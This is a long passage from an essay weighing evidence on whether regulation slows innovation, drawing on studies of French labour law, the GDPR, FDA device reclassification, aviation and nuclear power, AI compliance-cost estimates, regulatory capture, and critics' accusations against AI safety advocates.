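Reason's *Study Blames Regulation for Lower Rates of Innovation* presents the research as further support for "conventional wisdom". But these duties come from labour law, not product safety. Aghion and colleagues found that they reduced incremental inventions but not radical ones, which were identified by later citations or by the novelty of a patent's text. They think a company that is going to cross the threshold for these duties anyway tries for an invention big enough to make that worthwhile. An earlier comparison across countries found the opposite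 pattern, in which strict job protection discouraged radical inventions but not incremental ones. The effect on the quality of inventions is therefore unsettled even for labour law.

The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), seems to have had a much larger effect. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps, and that new releases fell by half after it took effect in 2018. They estimate that the law reduces users' long-run benefit from apps by about a third, not counting any gain in privacy.

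The number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40% after the law, so users lost some apps they would have liked. Most of the missing apps may still have been junk, or made their money by spying on people. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary from the American research bureau that published the paper, describes European apps as less intrusive after the law. A before-and-after comparison can pick up other changes in the store, though another cause would have to be large and sudden to explain this fall.

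Medical devices are a closer parallel to testing AI before release. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts them into three classes. Makers of Class III devices generally have to supply clinical evidence before selling them. Class II makers usually have to show that a device is equivalent to one already on sale, and most Class I makers only register their factories. In a survey of mostly young companies, the average cost of getting a device through the FDA process was $75 million for Class III and $24 million for Class II, with a ten-month delay for Class II devices.

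The FDA sometimes moves a type of medical device to a less strictly regulated class. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) compared these devices with similar ones that were not moved or were moved later. When devices such as soft contact lenses moved from Class III to Class II, patent filings and device submissions rose by 140–315%, and the new patents were cited more. Moves from Class II to Class I had a smaller effect on patents, but they brought in 72% more new companies and cut the price of outpatient procedures using the devices by 32%. Small companies with little experience of the FDA increased their innovation the most.

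These percentages describe small numbers of devices. In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, Fiedler, a health economist at the Brookings Institution, puts the increase after a move to Class II at 2.3 new devices a year, from a base of 0.5. He also doubts that the result applies to Class III generally, because the devices that the FDA chose to downgrade were very different from those it left in Class III.

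Rogers's most surprising finding is that serious injuries and other adverse events did not rise significantly after devices moved to Class II, and fell after moves to Class I. He credits the courts for part of this, because manufacturers whose devices moved to Class I lost the defence against lawsuits that FDA clearance had given them. The safety gains came mainly from larger companies, which have more to lose in court than small firms that can go bankrupt. Fiedler doubts the data because changes in reporting make it hard to compare injuries before and after the moves. The FDA's database began to include reports from hospitals in 1991, distributors in 1993 and manufacturers in 1996, and the agency moved many devices to Class I during the same period.

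If Rogers is right about liability, a legislature should be wary of letting AI developers use a passed test as a defence in court. An easy test that gave them legal immunity could leave the public less safe than no test.

His study is weaker evidence for deregulating frontier models than it seems from its numbers alone. It covers established types of device, and he calls review before sale a "compelling approach for high-risk, groundbreaking innovations". He would relax this review once people understand how a product fails.

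### When rules seem to help

In 1995 the business scholar Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules push companies to find cleaner and more efficient methods. The weak form of the Porter hypothesis holds that such rules lead to new inventions, though these may not save companies enough to cover the cost of the rules. In the strong form, the savings exceed the cost.

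Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, relies on the hypothesis to argue that governments need not give up safety rules to win an AI race. He says a meta-analysis of 58 studies confirms that environmental rules "consistently drive innovation", but his footnote describes a different outcome, higher productivity under strict but flexible rules. He also cites a review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can lead to inventions in cleaner technology, consistent with the weak form of the hypothesis.

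Abiri's best example is California's requirement that carmakers sell zero-emission vehicles. He credits the rule for Tesla's success, which is too simple because batteries also became much cheaper, but the rule did create a market for electric cars. A duty to test AI models would similarly create paying customers for better tests. It might shift AI research toward finding dangerous behaviour without making models more capable any sooner. Buterin would count that as progress, though Andreessen probably wouldn't.

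Safety advocates often cite aviation. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) point out in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* that in 1959 a passenger in the United States or Canada had a 1 in 25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure. The recent figure for the United States or the EU is 1 in 29 million, more than a thousand times lower. Air travel grew greatly over the same decades, so strict inspection does not have to stop an industry from flourishing.

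The numbers don't measure how much of the improvement came from the rules. Engines, radar and pilot training all got better, partly because crashes are bad for business. Congress created the Federal Aviation Administration in 1958, a year before the comparison starts, so the comparison includes no years before the agency existed. A falling crash rate also doesn't show whether certification delayed better aircraft.

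Alvarez says that distrust makes people hesitate to use AI. This supports oversight only if people trust AI more once someone has checked it. Eguiluz and colleagues list consumer trust among the benefits of the EU AI Act but don't measure it. A proper test would compare how many customers adopt two similar AI products when only one has passed an outside audit.

The closest evidence again comes from medical devices. Rogers cites earlier researchers who argued that approval builds demand, because buyers are willing to try an unknown company's product if a regulator has vouched for it. But in his own data, more new companies entered the market when review became lighter. For those devices, the burden of review seems to have outweighed whatever trust it added. Doctors already knew what a contact lens or a ventilator tube should do, and they may rely more on approval when a product is unfamiliar.

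Hundreds of millions of people started using chatbots before any American frontier law came into force, so a lack of audits hardly put off ordinary users. A hospital or bank that has to answer for an AI system's mistakes may be more cautious. If trust does raise adoption, the effect is more likely to appear among institutions like these.

### Nuclear power

Many people explain the decline of the US nuclear industry with Crawford's complaint that regulators had no incentive to weigh benefits against costs. New safety rules did make reactors more expensive, but demand for electricity also grew less than half as fast after the 1973 oil shock as before it, so utilities needed fewer new power stations. They later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Their last orders of that era came in 1978, a year before the accident at Three Mile Island led to another round of rules.

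The effects of construction costs and regulation on nuclear power are hard to separate. Owners spend billions on a reactor before it sells any electricity, and they pay interest on that money during construction. Suppose a new rule delays a plant by two years after the owner has spent $1 billion. The delay adds about $80 million in interest at 4%, and about $250 million at 12%, a plausible rate around 1980. The extra $170 million results from the delay and the high interest rate together, so it can't be attributed to either one alone. If demand is also weak, the owner may abandon the plant, and the rule then appears to be the cause.

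France built more than 50 reactors, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s, under its own safety regulations. It repeated a few standard designs, which avoided many of the changes that delayed American projects.

Regulation probably had a clearer effect on the direction of nuclear technology. *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) notes that researchers in the 1950s were working on dozens of reactor types. By 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts". Light-water reactors became dominant worldwide, although even then experts did not consider them the most promising design for either efficiency or safety. Engineers are only now returning to alternatives such as molten salt reactors. The government also subsidised the industry's liability insurance, so it encouraged nuclear power while narrowing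 what companies could build. France's cheap standard reactors were light-water reactors, which suggests that settling on one design also had advantages.

AI law could repeat the mistake. The first draft of the EU AI Act, from 2021, ran to more than 100 pages and did not mention large language models. Bryan and Teodoridis warn that a limit on model size could block larger models that might prove easier to understand and control. The American state laws contain no such limit. A law that required one particular test could still cause problems by giving developers a reason to build models that suit the test.

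Bryan and Teodoridis generally prefer liability to restrictions imposed in advance, which they would keep for "specific, foreseeable, and preventable harms". Restricting AI help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon fits that exception reasonably well, but a general power to review AI for anything that might go wrong does not.

### Does deregulation fail to speed things up?

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, goes further than Holmes, who says that good rules are compatible with innovation. Abiri calls the promise that deregulation speeds up innovation false and says the opposite is "quite often true". His argument about AI rests mostly on evidence from other industries and on company reports.

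Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which companies try out new products under supervision. Abiri reports that these companies got authorised 40% faster than under the regulator's ordinary procedure and raised 15% more money. Because this compares two kinds of regulation, it shows that an attentive regulator is better for companies than a slow one, but not how the companies would have done if they had needed no authorisation.

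His drug example has the same problem. The FDA's median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress let the agency charge companies fees, which paid for more reviewers, and passed later reforms. An agency with enough staff and a deadline can be far quicker than one without them, which is useful to know when designing an agency to test AI. But the median wait was still 9.9 months longer than it would have been if companies had needed no approval.

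Abiri also cites IBM's report that adopting common standards for recording the origin of data cut its data clearance time by about 60%. IBM was describing its own data programme, and no regulator had removed or imposed a rule. He offers a survey of institutional investors as "early data from AI-specific regulation", but the 57% who named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth were talking about digital assets such as cryptocurrency.

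Some of his evidence points the other way. He acknowledges that the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis, cost American banks more than $50 billion a year and burdened small banks most. To show that China regulates AI too, he notes that a mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot, an early Chinese rival to ChatGPT, by roughly six months. This is the article's most direct evidence of how a review before release affects an AI product.

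The delays in China seem to have become shorter. Eleven companies had approval less than a month after the country's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. Abiri says that most leading models were approved within weeks once developers knew what paperwork to submit. Chinese officials were partly checking for political content, so their timetable is a poor guide to how long it would take to test a model for biological weapons risks. China's experience still suggests that much of the delay from a new system comes at the start, while companies and officials work out what it requires.

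Abiri is more convincing about Europe. Following the legal scholar Anu Bradford, he attributes its technology gap with the United States mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour law. Critics who blame the whole gap on privacy and AI rules have to account for those causes, some of which are regulations themselves. But the app study shows that a rule can do damage without explaining the whole gap.

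Abiri's evidence supports the claim that well-run oversight slows companies much less than badly run oversight. He concludes that "how we regulate matters far more than whether we regulate", but almost none of his examples compare regulation with no regulation.

### Estimates for AI laws

California's SB 53 has been in force for only eleven months, and nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much it has delayed any model. The EU AI Act's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The available numbers are forecasts, and some of them are strange.

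Will Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, is sceptical of AI regulation. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) examined a rule proposed under President Biden that would have made developers of advanced models report to the Commerce Department every quarter. The department predicted 5,000 hours of work a year in total for at most 15 companies, which trade associations called far too low. Rinehart asked three chatbots to make their own estimates as if they were compliance officers. In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025), he repeated the exercise for New York's RAISE bill, which at the time still required third-party audits.

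The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of a strict draft of the rules for general-purpose models. The non-profit was campaigning for stricter rules than negotiators were considering at the time. Other estimates cover what the act calls high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, which need not involve a frontier model. Mills's *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (2026) and *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know as the AI Omnibus Enters* (2026), by the technology trade group ACT, attribute very different numbers to the European Commission.

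| Rule | Whose estimate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed US reporting rule | Commerce Department | about 333 hours a year per company |
| The same rule | chatbots, for Rinehart | 280 to 1,140 hours in the first year |
| RAISE bill before amendment | chatbots, for Rinehart | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, then 280 to 1,600 a year |
| EU draft for general-purpose models | The Future Society | about €0.8 million to €1.4 million per model |
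| EU high-risk rules | Commission, according to Mills | €23,850 to €40,400 per system |
| The same rules | Commission, according to ACT | hundreds of thousands of euros per product |

A chatbot's estimate of office work is a guess, and Rinehart himself calls such estimates "heroic". Official estimates can be just as bad. In 2018 government auditors found that one American agency had overstated a paperwork burden by more than 12 million hours and another had understated one by as much as $270 million.

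The highest estimate of RAISE's burden came from a critic trying to show that the bill was burdensome, and it was only 2,810 hours, or roughly one employee's work. Even at $1,000 an hour, the total would be $2.8 million, about 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company with full duties under the final act.

Both cost estimates for high-risk systems may be right. According to The Future Society, the Commission's 2021 assessment estimated that the technical documents for such a system would cost €20,000–30,000 and a new quality management system about €330,000. A medical supplier that already has quality controls might pay about the lower amount, while a start-up without any would pay much more. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into other products, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. ACT objects that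 the delay will not make compliance cheaper.

For a frontier developer, time matters more than these sums. The Future Society calls the cost of its draft rules negligible, at 0.07% of the investment in a model trained with 10²⁶ operations. But its calculation assumes that a five-person team would spend more than five months on the extra evaluations for such a model. If the team could start only after training had finished, the rules would cause a long delay. Developers could spend more to shorten it, by hiring more evaluators or testing partly trained versions. Given the sums involved, most would gladly do so.

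In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, an article for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation in Washington, Nagrath (2026) argues that compliance costs and potential fines could deter American investment and help China. The fines are the more serious concern because they can reach 7% of a company's worldwide annual revenue for prohibited uses of AI, far more than any estimate of paperwork costs. A company unsure what a regulator wants may hold a product back from Europe, and a count of compliance hours would not include that decision.

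The clearest interruption to frontier AI in the United States in 2026 was the 18-day suspension of Anthropic's two best models. It did not result from the frontier AI laws, so repealing SB 53 would not have prevented it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compares the suspension to an "informal, ad hoc evaluation process".

### Fixed costs and regulatory capture

Accelerationists also worry about which companies would survive regulation. Regulatory capture happens when established firms shape rules to serve themselves. Even a rule that costs every company the same amount can help them, because smaller rivals are less able to afford it.

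Suppose a safety law requires every company, whatever its size, to have a compliance team that costs $5 million a year. Suppose also that two companies each make a profit of 10 cents per dollar of sales before paying for the team.

| | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $20 billion | $40 million |
| Profit before the law | $2 billion | $4 million |
| Cost of compliance | $5 million | $5 million |
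| Profit after the law | $1.995 billion | loss of $1 million |

The large company loses a quarter of one percent of its profit, and the small one has to close, raise its prices or find a buyer. If the small company closes and the large one takes over all its customers at the same profit margin, the large company earns another $4 million. It pays $5 million for compliance, so it would still be better off without the law. If two such rivals close because of the law, it earns another $8 million and gains $3 million overall. Whether a big company gains from regulation therefore depends on how much business it would take over from weaker competitors.

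The Future Society's estimates show the same pattern with more realistic numbers. The largest model costs about 33 times as much to build as the smallest, but less than twice as much to bring into compliance. Compliance costs therefore fall from 1.34% of investment for the smallest model to 0.07% for the largest. Rogers's study suggests that experience also helps, since a company that has already taken ten devices through the FDA knows how to submit another.

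Revenue thresholds are meant to protect small companies. The small company in the example would pay nothing under a law with the states' $500 million threshold. But a company just below the threshold would lose profit by crossing it. At a 10% profit margin, a company with $499 million in revenue would make $49.9 million. At $501 million, it would owe $5 million for compliance and be left with $45.1 million. It would not get back to its old profit until revenue reached $549 million.

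This is the same valley as in France, but how much it matters depends on how fast a company grows. A company growing by 3% a year would take more than three years to go from $499 million to $549 million, and might well choose to stay below the threshold. One that doubles its revenue every year would take about seven weeks. A fast-growing AI developer therefore has little reason to stay below the threshold, especially if compliance costs less than $5 million.

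Thresholds based on computing power have different weaknesses. The EU's applies regardless of a company's revenue. The law firm Quinn Emanuel says that models much smaller than the best-known ones are crossing it, and that the added costs make those models less competitive. Companies also disagree about how to count computing power. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) describes unresolved questions about which activities belong in a model's total. It identifies only one earlier public set of guidelines, from the Frontier Model Forum, a group of major technology companies. Those companies may have been the only ones with the knowledge to write the guidelines, but letting them decide what counts can easily lead to regulatory capture.

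A revenue threshold that exempts small companies can also exempt a dangerous model. A start-up with billions from investors and no sales could train one of the world's most powerful models and stay below $500 million in revenue. California would still impose a few lighter duties on it, but would not require it to publish a safety framework. Computing power is a better measure than revenue for catching dangerous abilities, while revenue is better for protecting competition. The states apply their full rules only to companies above both thresholds, which favours competition.

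Regulating only the use of AI, as Andreessen Horowitz prefers, might not be easier on small businesses. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy think tank, notes that rules on use can be as onerous as rules on developers, and often much more so, citing the EU AI Act as an example. A rule on hiring software can apply to every employer that buys the software, whereas a rule on developers applies to a handful of rich companies. The EU has since offered smaller companies lighter documentation requirements, partly to avoid concentrating the market, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

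### From other industries to frontier AI

The studies of French firms, apps and devices are better evidence than most of what either side cites about AI, but their measures of innovation don't suit AI well. Frontier developers keep many of their most valuable methods secret, so a count of patents would miss much of what they invent. Counting new products isn't much better, because a single model can do the work of thousands of apps.

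The companies are different too. A law that deters a two-person app developer may barely affect a company that spends billions on training. But a delay could hurt that company more than it would hurt a contact lens maker, because its newest model may be the best in the world for only a few months, while people buy the same lenses for years. So the evidence on compliance costs probably overstates the danger to innovation from a disclosure law like SB 53, while the evidence on review times may understate the danger from a compulsory test.

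Rogers's advice to relax review as a technology matures is hard to apply to frontier models because developers replace them so quickly. But the tests can still mature. If evaluators learn to measure hacking ability quickly and reliably, a regulator could shorten that part of the review for every later model.

These studies also measure losses much better than benefits. Janßen and colleagues put no value on privacy, and the French model treats the duties as a tax, leaving out the value of a works council or safety committee to employees. That omission would matter more for frontier AI. A rule against a catastrophe that might happen once in fifty years would have visible costs every year, but the data would not show any catastrophe it prevented.

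Researchers could learn more about how much AI laws slow developers by comparing models' American and European release dates, provided they can separate the AI Act's effect from that of privacy and competition law. Comparing American states won't settle the question, because developers release the same models in all fifty. From 2028, Illinois's audits will also show how long an audit takes and what auditors charge.

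## How critics describe safety advocates, and how advocates reply

Much of the public argument over AI oversight is about the people who ask for it. Critics call them doomers, decels (short for "decelerationists"), Luddites or a cult. They also call the warnings a hoax or a psyop (a military term for an operation that manipulates opinion). These labels amount to four different accusations, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

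| Accusation | Typical labels | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Advocates dislike technology | Luddite, anti-AI | They would still oppose AI after developers fixed the problems they complain about |
| Their modest rules lead to a ban | decel | A way for the modest rule to make a ban more likely |
| They serve hidden interests | psyop, "Doomer Industrial Complex" | Signs that money or advantage explains their position |
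| The danger is invented | hoax, cult, doomer | Proof that they know it is false, or that their reasons for believing it are bad |

Some of these accusations cannot be true of the same person. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, blames the alarm partly on Luddism, then says that people in the industry spread scare stories because they profit from it, but someone who spreads fear to raise money for AI is not a Luddite.

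### Dislike of technology

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep-learning team and the education company Coursera, writes in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* that he respects people who sincerely fear human extinction from AI, though he deeply disagrees with them. He criticises organisations that survey the public to find messages that will turn people against AI, and the lobbyists, politicians and companies that then spread those messages. A British group had tested a range of such messages in a large study. Predictions of human extinction mostly failed. Warnings about AI in warfare and environmental damage worked better, and warnings about job losses and harm to children moved people to act. Ng therefore expects what he calls the "anti-AI coalition" to talk more about war and the environment.

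He takes those subjects seriously. He finds AI-enabled warfare alarming and supports limits on applications that hurt people, a position close to Andreessen Horowitz's preference for regulating how AI is used. But he worries that one-sided alarm will lead to laws that leave everyone worse off. He cites nuclear power as a precedent because he thinks oil companies spent years making people afraid of it. Weak demand and high interest rates also hurt the nuclear industry, so the precedent supports his argument less than he suggests.

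Research into messaging shows what persuades the public, not what the researchers believe. A malaria charity still cares about malaria if it finds that a photograph raises more money than a death rate. Ng offers a better test when he asks whether a critic's position is consistent. Suppose a group objects to a data centre's water use, and the owner installs a cooling system that recycles nearly all the water. If the group immediately raises another objection, and then another, water was never its real concern. A group that wants developers to test a model before release can pass Ng's test by accepting the model when the results are good.

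Many advocates reply that they build the technology themselves. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made this reply in an October 2025 essay, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". He compares the public to a child who is afraid of the shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds only furniture and clothes. With AI, Clark says, people turn on the light and find real creatures, because developers grow these systems and don't fully understand what they have grown. He calls himself a technology optimist and says he is also deeply afraid. He wants companies to listen to the public's worries and share more of what they know.

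Clark calls himself an "optimist" in an unusual sense, because he means that he expects AI to go further and faster than most people think. That is a forecast about AI's power, and someone who expected a terrible weapon to work would be an optimist in the same sense. His years at companies that build AI are better evidence that he likes the technology. There is similar evidence for the AI company employees who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter in July, and for Bores, who pays for two chatbots.

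"Luddite" is a poor fit even historically. The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, and many were skilled machine operators. They objected mainly to owners who used machinery to cut wages and make shoddy cloth.

The accusation of being anti-technology fits some of the movement's allies. A bill on chatbots or data centres can attract people who want less AI regardless of what safety tests find. But the bill will have the same effect whoever votes for it, and these people's dislike of AI is not evidence that the engineers who also support the bill share it.

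### A first step to a ban

Some advocates do want far more than safety reports. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with something like today's methods, but thinks "a sufficiently aggressive policy response" could prevent it (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025, *The Problem*). Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog is popular with people who worry about AI, supports a global pause, according to *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Sanders has a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. An opponent who knows of these positions can reasonably wonder whether supporters of a bill on incident reports want only the reports.

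This is an argument against the reports only if they would make a ban more likely. In a 2003 law review article, the American law professor Eugene Volokh described several ways one decision can lead to another that many supporters of the first never wanted. The first decision can make the second easier to carry out, as a register of gun owners would make it easier to confiscate guns. It can also change what people regard as normal, or show politicians which side is winning.

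All three could happen with AI. A government that wanted to stop frontier training would find New York's new oversight office useful. A law about catastrophic risk may also lead voters to take the risk seriously, but it could equally reassure them that officials are handling it, weakening demand for stronger measures. The first mechanism is limited too, because data centres large enough to train frontier models are hard to hide, and because the Commerce Department got Anthropic's two best models switched off in June without needing a safety law.

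The strength of a slippery-slope argument also depends on how many steps it involves. Suppose a permanent ban would need four more laws after a reporting rule, and each has an even chance of passing once the previous one has. The chance of a ban is then 6.25%. If it would have been 5% without the reporting rule, the rule adds 1.25 percentage points. An opponent should count that increase against the rule, along with its paperwork, and compare the total with what the reports would achieve.

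American frontier AI laws have moved in both directions so far. Legislators dropped the kill switch and mandatory audits, then Illinois brought audits back. Critics can point to Amodei, who now wants a power to block releases, as proof that advocates keep asking for more. But he changed his mind because of Claude Mythos Preview, which would have had the same abilities even if California had not passed SB 53.

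Ng supports federal preemption because he fears that a bad law in one state could stifle AI development everywhere. This is plausible, since developers sell the same models in all fifty states. But his argument is about who should write the rules, and it would apply even more strongly to a bad federal law.

Refusing modest rules could also lead to a ban. After a serious accident, a legislature with no testing body and no incident records would have few options other than doing nothing or stopping everything.

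Critics can fairly ask advocates what they ultimately want, and someone who testifies for a reporting bill while hoping for a ban ought to say so. Bensinger and Mowshowitz are open about their aims. Other supporters of the same bill need not share those aims, just as a taxi driver may vote for the same speed limit as someone who wants to ban cars from city centres.

### Hidden interests

David Sacks is the best-known source of the third accusation. He answered Clark's essay by accusing Anthropic of using fear as a strategy for regulatory capture. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks has since blamed the alarm on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a rich network that he says includes people from the Biden administration. When warnings about AI spread online in September, Sacks and the other hosts of the *All-In* podcast suggested that they were a coordinated psyop connected with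 the election season and the growing threat from open-source AI. Ng shares part of this suspicion. He thinks big AI companies call AI dangerous to block free models that compete with theirs.

The accusation draws on real financial ties. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped found the Future of Life Institute and led an early investment round in Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also invested early in Anthropic. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which pays for much of the AI safety research done outside companies. A safety researcher may therefore depend on a donor who has had a stake in Anthropic, a company that asks for AI rules.

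A stake in Anthropic is an odd reason to want a pause. Anthropic earns money by selling frontier models, so an investor who cared only about profit would want rules that Anthropic can meet and its rivals can't. That motive could explain support for audits, but not for a ban on what the company sells.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls three theories about why AI companies warn of disaster "clearly false": that they want to make their product sound powerful, to distract people from nearer harms such as plagiarism and water use, or to get governments to shut out competitors. Part of his evidence is that experts without a company to promote are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In the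 same survey, 72% wanted safety research to get more priority.

He also names people who gave up money. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic. Alexander's third kind of evidence is that the warnings are old. Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, and the transcript runs to 62 pages. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei didn't work in the technology industry. By 2017, while working at OpenAI, he was worrying about an arms race and asking how companies could cooperate.

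This is good evidence that Amodei didn't make up the danger to sell a chatbot. It is much weaker evidence against regulatory capture, because a sincere person can still prefer rules that suit his company, perhaps without noticing. Alexander also says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company. Hinton had worked at Google for a decade before he left in 2023 to speak freely, though by then he had nothing to gain from helping Google.

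President Trump raised an objection that is hard to reconcile with Sacks's. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes him asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". If the rules would bankrupt the companies, the companies aren't asking for them in order to get rich. Sacks could answer that the chief executives don't intend to let such strict rules pass and will settle for something that hurts only smaller firms. He would then need evidence about the rules themselves, and that evidence is mixed. The thresholds in the state laws exempt nearly all small firms, which weakens his case, but Anthropic also wants stricter controls on chip exports, which would hold back its Chinese competitors.

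In September, stocks slipped on the Monday after Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, as investors considered the prospect of lower demand for chips and data centres. The fall is some evidence against the theory that companies frighten people to raise share prices. It is weak evidence, because it covers one morning's trading and Anthropic's own shares weren't on the market yet.

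### The Model Republic analysis

Safety advocates ask the same question about their critics' money. Johnston (2026) tried to answer it using Twitter data in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published in the newsletter *Model Republic*. Tyler Johnston has a stake in the dispute. He founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that presses AI companies to keep their safety promises, and OpenAI subpoenaed the group in 2025.

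Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts and find dozens of accounts promoting the story that AI safety is a paid campaign to mislead the public. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. One called effective altruism a "doomer cult". (Many AI safety researchers came from this movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.) Others connected AI safety with the "woke left", criticised METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models), or argued that existing liability law can do the job of regulation. Versions of these arguments had long existed, but Johnston found that each spiked straight after Coxon resigned on September 8.

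Many of the loudest accounts had links to the AI industry or the government. Johnston names Leading the Future, two other groups that oppose AI regulation, Andreessen Horowitz, *All-In* and the White House. The White House had shared a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism". He also found active critics with no known industry ties, and a few on the left who dismiss safety fears as corporate hype. He grants that safety groups are well funded and deserve scepticism too, but concludes that the backlash was largely "a concerted messaging campaign" by people close to the industry.

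The posts can't establish on their own that industry money drives criticism of AI safety, mainly because of how Johnston chose the accounts. He looked for accounts that promoted a particular story and then asked who they were. Suppose 20 industry accounts and 2,000 unconnected people criticised safety advocates that month. A lobbying group's staff post all day because it is their job, so a search for prominent promoters could return most of the 20 and few of the 2,000. Testing the claim would require a sample of everyone who discussed AI safety, including those who defended it.

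The timing also has an innocent explanation. Coxon's thread had 173 million views by late September. When that many people see something in the same week, those who dislike it will complain that week, whether or not anyone has organised them. Support for AI safety rose at the same time, and Johnston treats that as a genuine shift in opinion. Better evidence of coordination would be payments, shared instructions, or unusual phrases that appeared in many accounts before any public event could have prompted them.

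His categories also mix insults, such as "doomer cult", with policy arguments, such as the claim that liability law can replace regulation. Some economists and lawyers hold that position for good reasons, and counting it as a line of attack makes the backlash look more hostile than it was.

Accounts tied to companies, super PACs and the White House played a large part in spreading the claim that safety advocates are a well-funded influence operation, though several of these accounts are run by people who work for such operations themselves.

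Émile Torres, a philosopher who thinks much of the AI safety movement grew out of a dangerous ideology, draws a similar inference in the opposite direction. In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026) sees in the publicity for Coxon's resignation "what appears to be a coordinated effort" by people who share that ideology. It may well have been coordinated, since someone who resigns in protest has good reason to tell friends and reporters beforehand. But a warning can be sincere even if its publicity was planned, and so can a planned reply.

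### What a bad motive would prove

If Sacks is entirely right about Anthropic, its leaders want oversight only to crush smaller rivals. Their motive would be greedy, but they would still want both AI to succeed and safety rules, and those wishes wouldn't contradict each other. A company scheming to dominate the AI market is betting everything on AI, so the accusation of regulatory capture, if true, would be a fairly good answer to the accusation of disliking technology.

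A bad motive doesn't show that a rule is bad either. In 2009 the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate cigarettes. Philip Morris, the country's largest cigarette maker, supported the law, and its rivals complained that limits on advertising would protect the lead of its Marlboro brand. They may have been right, but cigarettes still caused cancer, so anyone judging the law had to consider its effect on smoking as well as on Philip Morris.

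Competition and safety can even conflict, so that a policy companies favor out of greed is also the safer one. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that AI companies can afford costly precautions, such as closer monitoring or a delay when something looks wrong, only if they have a lead over their rivals and some market power. If he is right, a rule that strengthened the leading companies could be bad for customers and still reduce the danger. Decker's essay opens with an advertisement for Mechanize, an AI company, and a promise that the sponsorship doesn't affect his views. Although readers can't check that promise, they can check his argument, which would be equally good or bad if a safety charity had paid for it.

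Motive matters more when people have to take someone's word. Outsiders can't easily verify what a company's unreleased model did in a private test, so it makes sense to discount reassuring reports from the company selling it and, equally, alarming reports from a company that might profit from the alarm. Third-party audits should therefore appeal most to people who distrust Anthropic.

### An invented danger

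President Trump made the last accusation most bluntly on September 14, when he grouped the fear of an AI takeover with the Russia investigation and climate change. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He later told technology executives, over Jensen Huang's phone, that "the robots will not be taking over". He said he resisted safety rules because they would help China.

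The word "hoax" implies that the people who warn about AI know their warnings are false. Amodei's 2013 conversation is strong evidence that he believes his. Trump also said that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, presumably referring to actions such as the June suspension. A government has no reason to stop a company from releasing a harmless model. So by Trump's own account, some AI systems need outside control, and he rejects control by anyone other than the president.

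Other critics say the fear is sincere but badly founded, and they focus on attempts to put a number on the risk. In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Such estimates are called p(doom), for "probability of doom". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that the figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, thinks people who can't keep track of all the considerations make up a number instead.

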